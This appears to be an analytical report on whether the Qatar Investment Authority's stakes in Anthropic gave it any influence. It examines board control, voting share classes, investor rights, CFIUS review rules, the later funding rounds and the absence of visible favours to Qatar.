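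### Who controlled the board

When QIA invested in September 2025, Anthropic had five directors. Two were co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and a third was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, had appointed the other two, Confluent co-founder Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Neither the co-founders nor the trust's appointees had a majority on their own.

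Anthropic designed the trust to gain board seats in stages. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, dates its right to elect four directors to February 2026. The board had seven seats by the time the company listed in November, so those four are a majority. The trustees also appoint new trustees themselves, so ordinary shareholders have no part in choosing them.

Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, but the founders control that vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The share belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders. An outside investor therefore can't put anyone on the board without the support of the trust or the founders.

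Some investors have a board observer instead of a director. An observer reads the papers and joins the discussion but can't vote. Neither Anthropic nor QIA announced an observer when the fund invested, but companies often don't publicise such arrangements, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than the list of directors.

QIA sometimes wants a role in the start-ups it backs. At Builder.ai, which later collapsed, it held a board seat that entitled its director to question the executives and vote on major decisions. But QIA had led a $250 million round in Builder.ai, so it was in a good position to ask for a seat. It was not a lead investor in Anthropic's Series F.

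### What its votes would be worth

Apart from the founders' share, most of Anthropic's stock is either Class A, with one vote per share, or Class N, with no vote on general matters. Both classes have the same claim on profits. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, so if QIA owned 0.5% of the Class A shares, it would have about 0.25% of that vote.

A holding of 0.5% of the whole company would carry slightly more voting power if it were all Class A, because many of the other shares don't vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N. If all the remaining 72% were Class A, QIA would own 0.69% of that class and have 0.35% of the general vote. Other investors also hold Class N, so the figure would be slightly higher. If QIA's own shares were Class N, it would have no general vote.

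The registration statement's description of Class N holders doesn't establish which class QIA holds. It describes them as "primarily strategic business partners", such as Amazon and Google. A sovereign wealth fund doesn't seem to fit that description, but "primarily" allows exceptions, and a state fund might prefer non-voting shares for regulatory reasons.

The exact percentage makes little difference, because all the Class A shareholders together can't outvote the founders' share on general matters. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on changes that would harm the rights of that class in particular, but a holder of 0.5% of Class A would have only 0.5% of that vote.

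A prospectus might also leave out an investor of this size. American securities rules require a company going public to name every holder of more than 5% of a class of voting stock. At the $83 listing price, 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares was worth roughly $50 billion, so QIA could have owned many billions of dollars' worth without the company having to name it.

Outside shareholders had more power before the listing. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the company planned to give them some, partly to protect them from shareholder pressure. Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. If QIA's shares carried votes then, it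 may have been among the shareholders asked, but they were being asked to give up power to the founders.

The trust's control of the board also has limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's original design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that this provision would help Amazon and Google, which owned far more of the company than QIA could have bought in Series F.

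### Information, vetoes and the right to buy more

Investors in a private company often get rights from a contract rather than from their shares. NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a template from the American venture capital industry's trade association, lists the most common subjects of such a contract, including access to information, the right to buy shares in later rounds, and registration rights, which help investors sell their shares to the public.

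Anthropic included an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits it filed with its registration statement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The filing doesn't establish that QIA was a party to the agreement, and the industry template is only a guide to what investors usually ask for.

Access to information is the most plausible right for QIA to have had. Private companies commonly send larger investors annual and quarterly accounts, and sometimes a budget. If Anthropic did this, QIA might have known about its sales and spending before the public did. This could matter because QIA had also invested in xAI, a competitor, but xAI couldn't learn how to train a model like Claude from financial accounts. Such rights usually end when a company lists its shares and has to publish its accounts.

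QIA is much less likely to have had a veto of its own. Investors in a private round usually buy preferred stock, whose holders may have to approve certain decisions, such as creating a new class of shares that would be paid first in a sale of the company. They normally decide by majority vote. Even if the Series F investors voted separately, QIA would probably have had less than a tenth of the votes, and at most a quarter if it invested no more than each lead investor. Neither would be enough to block a decision that needed a simple majority.

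QIA could also have negotiated a side letter, a private contract that gives one investor extra rights. A company going public has to file its material contracts, but a letter with a small shareholder might not count as material. Rijo also found large parts of Anthropic's commercial agreements blacked out, which the rules allow for confidential terms that aren't material. An investor could therefore have special rights that don't appear in the exhibits.

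### Why a state fund might want a passive stake

American law gives a foreign state fund a good reason not to seek much influence over an American company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it.

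CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since Congress expanded its powers in 2018, it can also review some minority investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For those businesses, even a very small shareholding comes under review if it gives the investor any of the following:

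- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, an observer, or the right to nominate either
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

Financial information about the company's performance doesn't count as technical information. A fund can therefore receive the company's accounts without triggering a review, but a briefing on unpublished training methods would trigger one. The rules list some protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, that don't amount to control by themselves. A fund also doesn't count as acquiring control if it holds no more than 10% of the votes and invests purely passively.

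Whether Anthropic falls under the stricter rules depends on details such as how American export controls classify its technology. As a leading AI developer, Anthropic has to take the possibility seriously, and so does QIA, which hopes to invest $500 billion in the United States. QIA could avoid delay and questions about the Qatari state by taking a passive stake, which brings a share of the gains but no part in running the company. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the Trump administration also promised to keep welcoming passive investment from all foreign investors.

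These rules make it less likely that QIA had an observer or access to Anthropic's research, and they fit Amodei's plan for a "purely financial" investment. But they don't prohibit a larger role. QIA could have accepted a CFIUS review, and outsiders might never have heard about it because CFIUS keeps its cases confidential.

### QIA's later purchases

Amodei had worried about the soft power of investors who might invest again, and QIA did invest twice more. It announced in February 2026 that it had bought more shares in Series G, and in May that it had bought more in Series H. By then Anthropic's valuation had risen more than fivefold in nine months.

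QIA described both purchases as increases in its investment, meaning it put in more money. Its percentage of the company might still have fallen, because each round created new shares. To keep 0.5% of Anthropic, an investor has to buy 0.5% of the new shares in each round.

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Part of the company sold | Cost of buying or keeping 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | $915 million |
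| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | $150 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | $325 million |

An investor that owned 0.5% after Series F and then bought no more shares would have owned about 0.43% after Series H. QIA could therefore have invested about another $100 million and still ended up with a smaller fraction than it started with.

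Anthropic's announcement of Series H doesn't name QIA. The full text, which GIC (2026) also published, lists four leads, six co-leads and 18 other significant investors. The list includes MGX, a Gulf investor, and Temasek, a Singaporean state investor. It may not be complete, so it is consistent with QIA's statement that it took part. QIA was most likely left out because its contribution was small for a $65 billion round. A reluctance to mention Gulf money wouldn't explain the omission, since Anthropic named MGX.

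GIC had the same role as QIA in Series F, but it then helped lead both later rounds. GIC (2026) presented the first of these as an example of its "lifecycle investment approach". GIC's record shows that a state fund could become a major backer of Anthropic within months. QIA doesn't appear to have done so, and Anthropic would have found QIA easier to replace than GIC.

The later purchases could even mean that Anthropic had influence over QIA. When a company's valuation is rising this fast, investors compete for a limited number of shares, and the company can decide who gets them. An investor that wants to join the next round has a reason not to make demands. A contractual right to buy new shares would weaken that reason, but it would also mean that Anthropic didn't have to do QIA any favours in return for QIA's money.

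Qatar's soft power was probably greatest between September 2025 and May 2026, when Anthropic was raising money privately every few months. Since then the company has become much less dependent on any single fund. Mowshowitz calculates from the registration statement that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and Zinner reports that it expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Another $1 billion from QIA would add less than 1% to those proceeds. Anthropic still has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, so it may want Gulf money again, but it can now also sell shares on the stock market.

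Amazon, Google and Microsoft have far more obvious ways to pressure Anthropic than QIA does. Anthropic wrote in its filing that they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. QIA has no known role of this kind in Anthropic's business.

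### Looking for favours to Qatar

Any influence QIA had might show in what Anthropic did for Qatar. The fund's statements and the press coverage of its purchases contain no evidence that Qatar received a data centre, a special sales agreement or a change of policy in return for its investment. Anthropic has expanded its computing capacity in other countries. In September 2026 it signed a deal for its first data centre in Australia, according to *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre* (2026) in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula.

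This is only weak evidence that QIA had no influence, since Qatar may not have wanted any of these things. If it asked for something, the request and Anthropic's answer would probably have been private. Influence could also have kept Anthropic from doing something, such as publishing a criticism of Qatar or lobbying for a restriction on chip exports.

The lack of visible favours is only weak evidence that QIA has no influence over Anthropic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that QIA has real influence, and a 20% chance that such influence would have produced a visible favour by now. Seeing no favour should lower the 10% only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the drop will be small for anyone who expects most influence to stay hidden.

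A deal with the Qatari government wouldn't show whether the stake gave Qatar any say either. Amodei had told his staff that he wanted to serve customers in the Middle East, so Anthropic might sell Claude to a Qatari ministry for the same reason it sells to anyone else. Better evidence would be a decision that helped Qatar and that Anthropic had no good commercial or safety reason to make.

Anthropic's public positions are mixed evidence of Qatari influence. The policy paper that Biddle criticized came out in the month of QIA's third purchase. An authoritarian government would be unlikely to request such a paper, but it focused on China and so would have done Qatar little harm. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei softened his position on data centres in a way that Gulf governments would like, but he justified this by the need to compete with China, which had concerned him since before QIA invested.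 If Gulf money did affect his thinking, MGX is at least as likely a source as QIA, because he had recently discussed funding with MGX.
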